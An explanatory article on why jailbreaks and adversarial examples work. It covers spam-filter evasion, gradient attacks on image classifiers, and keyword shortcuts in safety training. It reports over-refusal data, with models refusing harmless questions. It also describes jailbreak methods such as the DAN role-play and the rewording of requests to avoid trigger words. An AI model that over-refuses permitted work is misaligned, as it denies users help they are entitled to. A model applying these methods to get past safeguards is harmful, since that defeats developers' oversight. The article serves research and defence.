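# Jailbreak and evasion attacks: how inputs exploit gaps and false cues in what models have learned

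## How learned rules differ from intended ones

A machine-learning model learns its rule from examples. To build a spam filter, developers collect messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the filter until its classifications mostly match those marks. This learned rule can differ from the intended rule, the one the developers wanted, although the two usually give the same result on ordinary mail. An evasion attack is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model misjudge it, without changing the model itself. A jailbreak is the corresponding attack on a language model, a system such as ChatGPT that writes text in reply to a request. It gets the model or its safeguards to allow what the developers built them to refuse.

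Prompt injection and data poisoning are often discussed alongside these attacks. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples, so the model is already faulty when training ends. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classes an attack as a jailbreak if it defeats the designer's intent and as a prompt injection if it defeats the user's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines prompt injection more broadly, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to trusted instructions, so a user can commit one too.

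### How a classifier draws a boundary

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It works on features, which are numbers that describe each input, such as the counts of certain words in an email. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gives a description that fits most classifiers. A function *g* gives every input *x* a score, and the classifier labels the input legitimate if *g(x)* is below zero and malicious otherwise. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the score is *g(x) = w·x + b*, which multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and then adds a constant *b*.

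Suppose a filter gives the word "prize" a weight of +2 and "agenda" a weight of −1, with a bias *b* of −1. A message that contains "prize" once scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "agenda" twice, the score falls to −1 and the message goes through, although it still advertises the prize.

Training sets the weights so that the classifier makes few errors on the labelled examples. Where examples of both classes lie close together, they tightly constrain where the boundary can run. The classifier also returns a score for inputs far from any example, but training does almost nothing to constrain that score. A neural network has many more adjustable numbers and can bend its boundary into complicated shapes, but it has the same problem in regions without data.

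### How a language model learns to refuse

Language models learn their rules in stages, which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of internet text, most of it of low quality, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This gives it a broad range of abilities, including some its developers don't want it to have. Next, the developers train it on a much smaller set of good example answers. People then compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict those choices, and a final round of training makes the language model more likely to give replies that the second model scores highly.

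Safety training uses these later stages to teach refusal. Developers supply examples of harmful requests, where the preferred reply is to decline, and harmless ones, where it is to help. The model learns a boundary between requests it answers and requests it refuses. It learns this boundary from the examples, not from a written definition of "harmful", and it sees far fewer of them than it saw when learning language.

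Companies then add safety classifiers that an attacker also has to get past. Some are separate models that read the request, the reply or both, and others are detectors that monitor the main model's internal activity while it writes. But a safety classifier has also learned its rule from examples, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can be attacked themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

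### Corner cases and spurious correlations

A learned rule can go wrong in two different ways. One involves corner cases, which are inputs so rare in training, or so completely absent, that the examples did not settle how to treat them. If every harmful request in the safety training was in English, the examples do not settle how the model should treat the same request in Zulu, so its response is partly an accident of training.

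A learned rule can also differ from the intended one because of spurious correlations, which are links between a surface cue and the right answer that held in the training data but are not the reason for the answer. A rule that relies on such a link because it is easier to learn than the intended rule is called a shortcut. In these cases, the training examples do favor a particular rule, but it is the wrong one.

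Research on jailbreaks does not always distinguish corner cases from shortcuts. *Jailbroken* (2023), a prominent account by Wei and colleagues of why safety training fails, gives "mismatched generalization" as one cause, meaning that pre-training gives a model abilities that extend to inputs its safety training does not reach. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets this as a failure of the safeguards to cover certain unsafe queries, which is a matter of corner cases. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training, with its limited data, tends to overfit, so the model fits peculiarities of the training examples, which is closer to a shortcut. The second cause in *Jailbroken* is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to be helpful and to be safe, and an attacker can word a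 request so that the two aims conflict. This cause does not reduce neatly to either kind of error in the data.

### Average accuracy and the chosen input

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. A word on the developer's watch list occurs in 480 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. The model learns the rule "refuse if the word is present". This shortcut would allow 20 of the harmful requests and refuse 20 of the harmless ones.

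| | Word present | Word absent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful requests | 480 refused | 20 answered |
| 500 harmless requests | 20 refused | 480 answered |

The rule is right for 960 of 1,000 requests, or 96 per cent, and it will score about the same on fresh requests from the same source. It refuses 20 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, an error called over-refusal. It also answers 20 harmful requests that lack the word.

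If an attacker notices the word and sends only harmful requests without it, the rule gets every one of them wrong. The rule has not changed, but its 96 per cent accuracy was an average over a particular mixture of requests, and the attacker sends a different mixture. The attack would barely show in the developer's monitoring. If such attackers made up one per cent of all traffic and everyone else behaved as before, measured accuracy would fall from 96 to about 95 per cent.

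The relevant measure for security is worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs on which the rule stays right whatever the attacker does within stated limits. If the attacker may reword a request as long as its meaning stays the same, and every harmful request in the example can be worded without the listed word, then the rule's worst-case accuracy on the 500 harmful requests is zero. Across all 1,000 requests it is 48 per cent, because the rule is still right on 480 of the harmless ones, whose senders have no reason to attack. A figure for worst-case accuracy means little without the limits on the attacker.

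In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) plot the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers against the strength of an attack. The first is more accurate when there is no attack, so a developer who looked only at that result would choose it. But its accuracy drops faster as the attacker gains more freedom to alter the input, so a developer who expects attacks may do better with the second.

More data of the same sort would not repair the keyword rule. With 100,000 requests in the same proportions, it would still be 96 per cent accurate. Only the 40 exceptions contain information that could correct it, and a training procedure that minimises average error can improve accuracy by at most four percentage points by learning from them. Deliberately adding harmless requests that contain the word and harmful ones that do not would help. Fixing a corner case requires examples of a kind missing from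 the data, and somebody has to think of that kind first.

### From spam filters to chatbots

Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest evasion work to 1988, while Biggio and Roli start in 2004. That year, Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could fool a linear filter and leave the message readable. Both dates precede the discovery that tiny changes to an image fool neural networks, which is where many later papers begin. Domingos (2004) wrote in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all methods of the day assumed that whatever produces the data does so independently of the classifier. But spammers watch the filter and adjust, so a filter could get worse quickly once it was in use, and the only remedy at the time was for people to rebuild it repeatedly by hand.

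One favourite technique was to exploit a misleading cue by padding a spam message with words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek studied this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that adding random or merely common words, without feedback from the filter, did not work against a naive Bayes filter, which combines the evidence of individual words as if they were independent. The attacker needed to know something about the learned rule. Around the same time, spammers also put their text inside attached pictures, a kind of input the text filters had not covered. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat both.

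Stating how much the attacker knows became a standard part of describing any attack. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Intermediate cases are often called grey-box. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing, since someone who attacks a malware detector at least knows that it detects malware and has some idea of which changes to a file could matter.

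In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues tested how much an attacker's knowledge of a classifier matters. They took 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files and trained classifiers on half of them at a time. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing parts of a PDF tends to break it, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. With full knowledge of a linear classifier, tuned to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless files, the attacker evaded it almost every time after 5 to 10 additions. A second attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not its weights. This attacker collected 100 files, recorded how the target labelled them, trained a substitute on those labels and created files to evade the substitute. Those files evaded the target only slightly less often.

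Both sources of error appeared in the experiment. The attack most often added keywords that occurred mainly in legitimate files. These were misleading cues, because anyone can add them to a malicious file. Biggio and colleagues also describe "blind spots", regions that the classifier labels legitimate despite having hardly any training data there. They suggest penalising such regions during training, but expect that this would probably cause more false alarms. Robustness claims should also be read with some care, because an attack can fail when its search is poor. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the linear classifier because their score barely changed over large regions, which left the search for a better input with no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, it succeeded far more often.

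Before ChatGPT, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model never to include violent scenes. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the training made such scenes less likely, but skilled prompt writers could still get them. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 with training to refuse some requests, and conceded that it would sometimes refuse acceptable requests and answer ones it should refuse. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collects several ways around the refusals that users found by the end of the first day. In a well-known later jailbreak, users asked the chatbot to play DAN, short for "do anything now", another AI to which OpenAI's rules did not apply. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes the slurs and conspiracy theories the chatbot produced in response. These users had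 only black-box access and worked by trial and error. The accounts collect successes, so they show that the refusals could fail but give little indication of how often.

Researchers report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works. Kumari's news article *Explained* (November 2026) gives an example of the first. The AI company Anthropic reported that its safety classifiers cut the rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The second rate can be much higher. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made 50 attempts at one request would have about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why researchers have to state which rate they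 are reporting.

A rate measured on a fixed list of old prompts is also an average over that list. Nasr and colleagues therefore want developers to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes against that defence. They also allow the attacker plenty of computing power, arguing that a defence offers no real computational security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

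## Why tiny changes fool image classifiers

Any reader could see the harmless words that spammers added to their messages, but much smaller changes can fool image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that neural networks classified correctly and altered them so slightly that people could hardly tell the difference. The networks then misclassified the altered images, which the researchers called adversarial examples. These are evasion attacks under a strict limit on how much the attacker may change.

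To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change *r* that made the network classify *x + r* as *l*. Finding the exact answer is too hard, so they approximated it by minimising

*c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)*

The first term penalises large changes. The loss measures error and falls as the network becomes more confident in the label *l*, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The search succeeded on every image tried with every network studied. AlexNet, a prominent photo classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich".

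Random changes do far less damage than deliberately chosen ones. In an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, an effect researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They made adversarial examples for a network from the first half and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network trained on the other half got 43 per cent of these images wrong, compared with 2.7 per cent of images with equally strong random noise. Without the enlargement, it got 5.9 per cent of the adversarial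 examples wrong. Transfer is therefore partial and depends heavily on the size of the change.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" so improbable that ordinary test images almost never fall into them, yet so densely scattered that almost every image is near one. They compared this to the rational numbers among the reals, and said they did not deeply understand how often such pockets occur. This idea does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the pockets were quirks of one network, a network trained on different images should have them in different places.

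### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed almost the opposite explanation, that networks fail because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Take a linear score *g(x) = w·x + b* and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. If *η* is the list of changes, the new score is

*g(x + η) = g(x) + w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ*

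Each term can add at most ε|*wᵢ*|, which happens when the attacker moves that input by the full ε in the direction of the weight's sign. The largest possible shift in the score is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε*mn* for *n* inputs with mean absolute weight *m*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and the attacker may change each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. The score can then shift by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with a logistic function, this shift can raise a class's probability from 5 to 95 per cent.

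Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect. If each value were equally likely to go up or down, most of the changes would cancel out, and with every weight at 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.015. This explains why noise and chosen changes had different effects in the digit experiments.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that developers build them from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attack designed for a linear model should work on them too. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the network's loss once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

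*η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))*

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* is the network's weights and *y* is the correct label. At an ε of 0.25, the change is visible but the digits are still legible. A linear classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The main evidence for the linear account is that such a crude, single-step method works so well.

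The account also explains transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network fool another. The direction of the change is what matters, so these examples fill broad regions, and another network with roughly similar weights will probably fail in the same regions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving examples made for the deeper network to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The second is strongly non-linear and responds only to inputs near certain learned points. When the deeper network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the radial basis function network. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain every shared mistake.

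A later test found evidence against the strict form of this account. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) takes the linear account to assume that an image and its altered version lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the account's fundamental assumption. The finding does rule out the exact version, but the effects of small changes can still add up across several regions if the slopes in them point broadly the same way.

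The arithmetic shows how small changes can produce a large shift for a given set of weights. Neither the arithmetic nor this test explains why training would give weight to pixel patterns that people ignore.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) answered in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small change can make it point to the wrong class. Training for accuracy rewards useful features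 whether or not they are robust, so a network will learn both kinds.

The researchers tested this by building two altered training sets. They designed the first so that only robust features predicted the label. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on attacks so that it would learn to resist them. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the training image. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Any features the robust network ignored still came from the unrelated image, so they carried no information about the label.

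A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images did well on the original test images and resisted attacks to some extent. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) using CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Their network classified 84.5 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and 42.2 per cent when an attacker could change each value by up to 3/255. A network trained on the original photos scored 3.7 per cent under the same attack. At 8/255, the new network's accuracy fell to 2.0 per cent, while the adversarially trained network's was 61.6 per cent. Changing the data therefore passed on only part of the robustness. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features.

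The second kind of data looks mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network would classify it as the target, and then gave it that label. A photo that plainly shows a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They made one version with random target classes and another with a fixed rule, under which every dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones.

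| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large photo collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule's result is lower but more convincing. In the random version, the tiny change might add a faint trace of the target class's visible features, and a separate analysis by Gabriel Goh found that a network can gain a little accuracy from such traces. With the fixed rule, the visible features consistently indicate the wrong answer, so a network that had learned from them would label the dogs in the test set as cats and score below chance. The trained network could reach 43.7 per cent only by learning from the tiny changes, which must therefore contain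 patterns that also occur in real photos of the target class.

These patterns resemble the spurious correlations described earlier, and accuracy on a normal test set likewise gives a developer no reason to suspect them.

If different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, an attack that manipulates those features should transfer from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule data, which they had made with a single network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the data.

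Preetum Nakkiran objected in 2019 that some adversarial examples are plain errors with no useful pattern behind them, and he constructed some to show this. Crawford and colleagues repeated his experiment, using an attack designed to fool one network while others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, kept giving the correct label. They then trained new networks on the resulting images with their false labels. These networks scored 11.3 per cent with random target classes and 7.8 per cent with the fixed rule, about as good as guessing. The team's networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples had scored 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

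Ilyas and colleagues replied that vulnerability can have other causes, but claimed that useful non-robust features exist and are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supported them, since the adversarial examples that did not transfer between models were the ones that taught a new network nothing. The reply is sound, but it implies that their paper's title is too strong, because some adversarial examples evidently are bugs.

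Stronger attacks exploit these bugs less often. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and checked whether the altered images also affected four others of the same design. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, about 40 per cent of successful attacks hardly affected the other four. At 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did so. Very small changes seem more likely to trigger errors peculiar to one network, while larger changes mostly manipulate patterns that all the networks use.

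### More features than dimensions

A third explanation is based on how networks store information. A layer with 100 dimensions represents an image as a list of 100 numbers. Researchers often think of a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in this 100-dimensional space. The further the layer's activity extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Only 100 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the layer can hold more than 100 features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

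The price is interference. If feature *i* has direction *vᵢ* and strength *aᵢ*, a later part of the network that looks for feature *j* gets

*aⱼ + the sum over all other features of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)*

The product *vᵢ·vⱼ* measures the overlap between two directions and is zero when they are at right angles. Most features are absent from an ordinary image, so the unwanted sum stays small and the network can learn to ignore it. Suppose 200 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.05. An ordinary image that contains five of them at full strength adds 0.25 to the reading for feature *j*. An attacker who activates all 200 at a tenth of full strength adds 1.0, and the network reacts as if feature *j* were fully present. As in the linear account, many small changes add up, but here the overlaps determine which changes work.

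Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea with toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data with features of varying rarity, because rarer features lead a network to use more superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Of the two networks they examined in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference between features as the robust one.

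Superposition is much harder to measure in real networks. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They applied these to versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained to different degrees. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. But adversarial training could also simplify a network's activity in some other way, which might have the same effect. Gorton and Lewis could not think of a specific alternative, but they acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

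They also counted the features that were active during an attack. In the last stage of ResNet18, an attack that took many small gradient steps raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that attackers exploit interference among many features, but the one-step result suggests that a large rise in active features is not common to all attacks.

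In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, with experiments that first appeared in 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues set up a task whose intended rule they knew exactly. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most total evidence. The network had to compress the inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers could recompute the right answer after each attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right one.

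A formula based on the overlaps between the class directions predicts the most effective attack, and its predictions closely matched the attacks that a gradient search found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is unsurprising because these networks are linear. For a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the gap between two class scores, so a gradient search could hardly have found a different attack.

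Without compression, when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the others. The researchers made 1,000 attempts at each attack strength they tested, and none succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer.

Stevinson and colleagues used the same task to study transfer. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind. When the inputs varied independently, each network arranged its overlapping features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs tended to occur in pairs, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33 per cent transferred. A stronger pattern of correlation across all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98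 per cent transferred. All the networks were more than 95 per cent accurate, so the differences in transfer came from how they had learned to do the task.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changes the label from "truck" to "car" also shifts the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". The researchers predicted these shifts from the overlaps in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate on unaltered images, at 58.7 per cent against 89.3 per cent for the ten-dimensional one.

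They then removed the narrow layer and varied weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights that tends to make a network use fewer dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition can therefore matter even in networks that nobody has deliberately narrowed. But attacks also succeeded at 29 dimensions, where overlaps in the last layer predicted very little about them. Interference in earlier layers, which this method does not measure, may have contributed.

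### Evidence that separates the accounts

Transfer alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because each attributes it to something that networks trained on similar data share, whether that is similar weights, the same non-robust features or the same overlaps. All three could be true at once. Transfer is evidence against the original idea of scattered pockets, at least as a complete explanation, and so is the fact that networks learned from seemingly mislabelled photos.

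The toy task of Stevinson and colleagues better distinguishes between the explanations. Some versions had only seven inputs, too few for tiny changes to add up to a large shift. When the inputs varied independently, the data also contained no hidden patterns of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because every input was valid evidence for its class. The networks were still vulnerable. Without compression, the vulnerability disappeared even though the network was still linear. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples. The weights must also depart from the intended rule, and compression is one cause of this.

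Superposition is not the only cause of this vulnerability. Some of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 were purely linear, mapping 784 pixels directly to ten digit scores with no narrow layer to force features together. One of them failed after changes about as small as those that defeated the deeper networks. Stevinson and colleagues accordingly claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further, suggesting that it may be the primary cause. They argue that it could also explain why networks learn from mislabelled adversarial examples, since an attack would activate mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this.

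The clearest evidence for more than one cause comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that disturbs a network's weights instead of its input images. Crawford and colleagues found that, at an attack strength of 3/255, it reduced the share of attacks that hardly affected other networks from about 40 to 16 per cent. The smallest change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at an average of 0.013 per value, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. If both weaknesses had the same cause, it would be hard to explain why sharpness-aware minimisation mostly removed one and left the other unchanged.

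### From pixels to words

All these experiments used images or artificial numbers, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts. An attacker can't do this with text, because a word can't be moved 1/255 of the way towards another word. The pixel values in a digital image also change in steps, but each step is too small to see, and a photo has 150,528 values an attacker can change. Replacing a single word is visible and can change the meaning of the whole sentence.

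The limit ε therefore has no direct counterpart in text. An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a language model usually doesn't need to hide the change from a human reader, and only has to preserve the purpose of the request. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, but searching them is difficult. A language model converts each token into a list of continuous numbers, so an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient, but following it rarely leads to numbers that match a real token.

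The basic arithmetic of the linear account also applies to text, as with the padded spam messages, but the changes available to the attacker are fewer and larger. The account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that text models, too, will generally use whatever predicts the label, including cues that people would consider irrelevant. Their experiment with mislabelled photos has no exact equivalent in text, though, because it relied on changes that a person could not see.

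Superposition seems very likely in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, represents text with 4,096 numbers at each position and uses them to score more than 128,000 possible tokens, so the directions for those tokens must overlap. The researchers did not test any attacks on text, so their work does not show whether jailbreaks exploit such overlaps. Their transfer results give reason to expect that language models trained on similar data will share some weaknesses, but the 98 per cent figure came from artificial data designed to make the networks alike, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a jailbreak will carry over from one chatbot to another.

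## Surface cues that models mistake for harm

Safety training can produce a rule much like the invented keyword rule described earlier. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, where to buy a can of coke, and it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. Over-refusals like this annoy users, but they can also reveal a security weakness, since a model that refuses because of a word may stop refusing when an attacker leaves the word out.

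### Testing a cue in two directions

Researchers can test whether refusals depend on a cue by varying the cue and the intent separately. They can change the wording, grammar or style of a harmful request while keeping what it asks for. A model that has learned the intended rule will still refuse. They can also keep the cue but make the request harmless, and the model should then help.

If a model answers a reworded harmful request, it may have relied on the original wording to recognize harm, but the new wording may also be a corner case. Refusing a harmless request is better evidence of a shortcut, because something other than the intent must have triggered the refusal. But a model that refuses almost everything would also refuse harmless requests, so researchers have to check that it answers ordinary questions.

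*XSTest* uses harmless questions that contain surface cues of harm. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of them, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word that also has a dangerous meaning, as in killing a computer process, and others mention a historical atrocity or violence in a video game. The researchers then made small edits to turn these questions into 200 clearly harmful requests for comparison. They tested two of the models with and without a safety-focused system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation).

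| Model | Harmless questions refused fully | Refused partly | Harmful requests refused fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B without it | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put violence in a safe setting such as a game, but only 3 of the 25 that asked for public information about well-known people and places. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model relies too heavily on keywords. Words like "killing" probably occurred mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but they could not check this because Meta has not published the training data. Whether a word triggers a refusal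 can also depend on the system prompt, since removing it cut full refusals from 38 to 14 per cent without any change to the model's weights.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides a newer set of 580 prompts, 340 harmless and 240 harmful. It labels the words in each prompt that are most likely to cause a refusal, so researchers can check a suspected cue directly.

### How an easy cue crowds out intent

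Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, use this tendency to explain why safety training so often produces shortcuts. They consider a simplified model whose prediction is

*θ_S·S + θ_C·C*

Here *S* is an easy cue, such as a word or a formatting marker, and *C* is the intent of the request. The weights, *θ_S* and *θ_C*, start untrained. After each example, training computes an error *e* and changes the weights in proportion to *e·S* and *e·C*.

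At first the error is large, so both weights change. The easy cue looks nearly the same in every example, and its updates keep pushing in the same direction. Because harmful intent takes many forms, its updates vary and partly cancel out, and its weight grows more slowly. Refusals are also nearly identical, so the easy cue is soon enough to predict them. The error then approaches zero, and so does *e·C*, although the model has hardly learned to recognise intent. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

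With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the update is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. If the easy cue raises the probability of a correct refusal from 0.5 to 0.99, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, and the update that teaches the model to use intent becomes 50 times smaller.

Mathematics is different because the answer changes from problem to problem. No constant cue can predict it, so the error stays large until the model learns something about the problem itself.

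Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, can run out of signal in another way. In the method that Liu and colleagues mainly used, called GRPO, the model writes several replies to a request, and training compares each reply's reward with the group's average:

*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply to a request is a refusal that earns the full score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that request. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

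Liu and colleagues offer the simplified model as an intuition, not a theorem about real networks. It treats the easy cue as almost constant, so the shortcut it describes amounts to refusing everything. If all the training requests are harmful, that rule makes no mistakes, and a model that understood intent would earn no extra reward. The lack of harmless examples could therefore explain much of the over-refusal even without gradient starvation.

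### Format first, then words

Liu and colleagues looked for these effects in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They distinguish shortcuts based on sensitive words from shortcuts based on format. The format cues come from the chat template, the hidden text that wraps a conversation. The template marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and sometimes includes an instruction on how to lay out the reasoning.

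During reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues tracked the reward, the over-refusal rate, the size of the updates and the template gap (how much worse the model resists harmful requests without the template). Over the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, and over-refusal and the template gap rose with it. They infer that the model was learning to refuse whenever it saw the template. From step 40 to step 100, the template gap narrowed while over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as the model shifting from format to words as its cue for refusing. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the training signal became very weak. The curves fit this account but do not show which words the model was using at each stage.

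Removing the template made some safety-trained models resist far fewer harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to imitate safe answers, resisted 99.0 per cent of attacks based on the StrongReject set with the template and 77.7 per cent without it. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. Before safety training the gap was 1.2 points, but the model then resisted fewer than half of the requests in either format, so its resistance had less room to fall.

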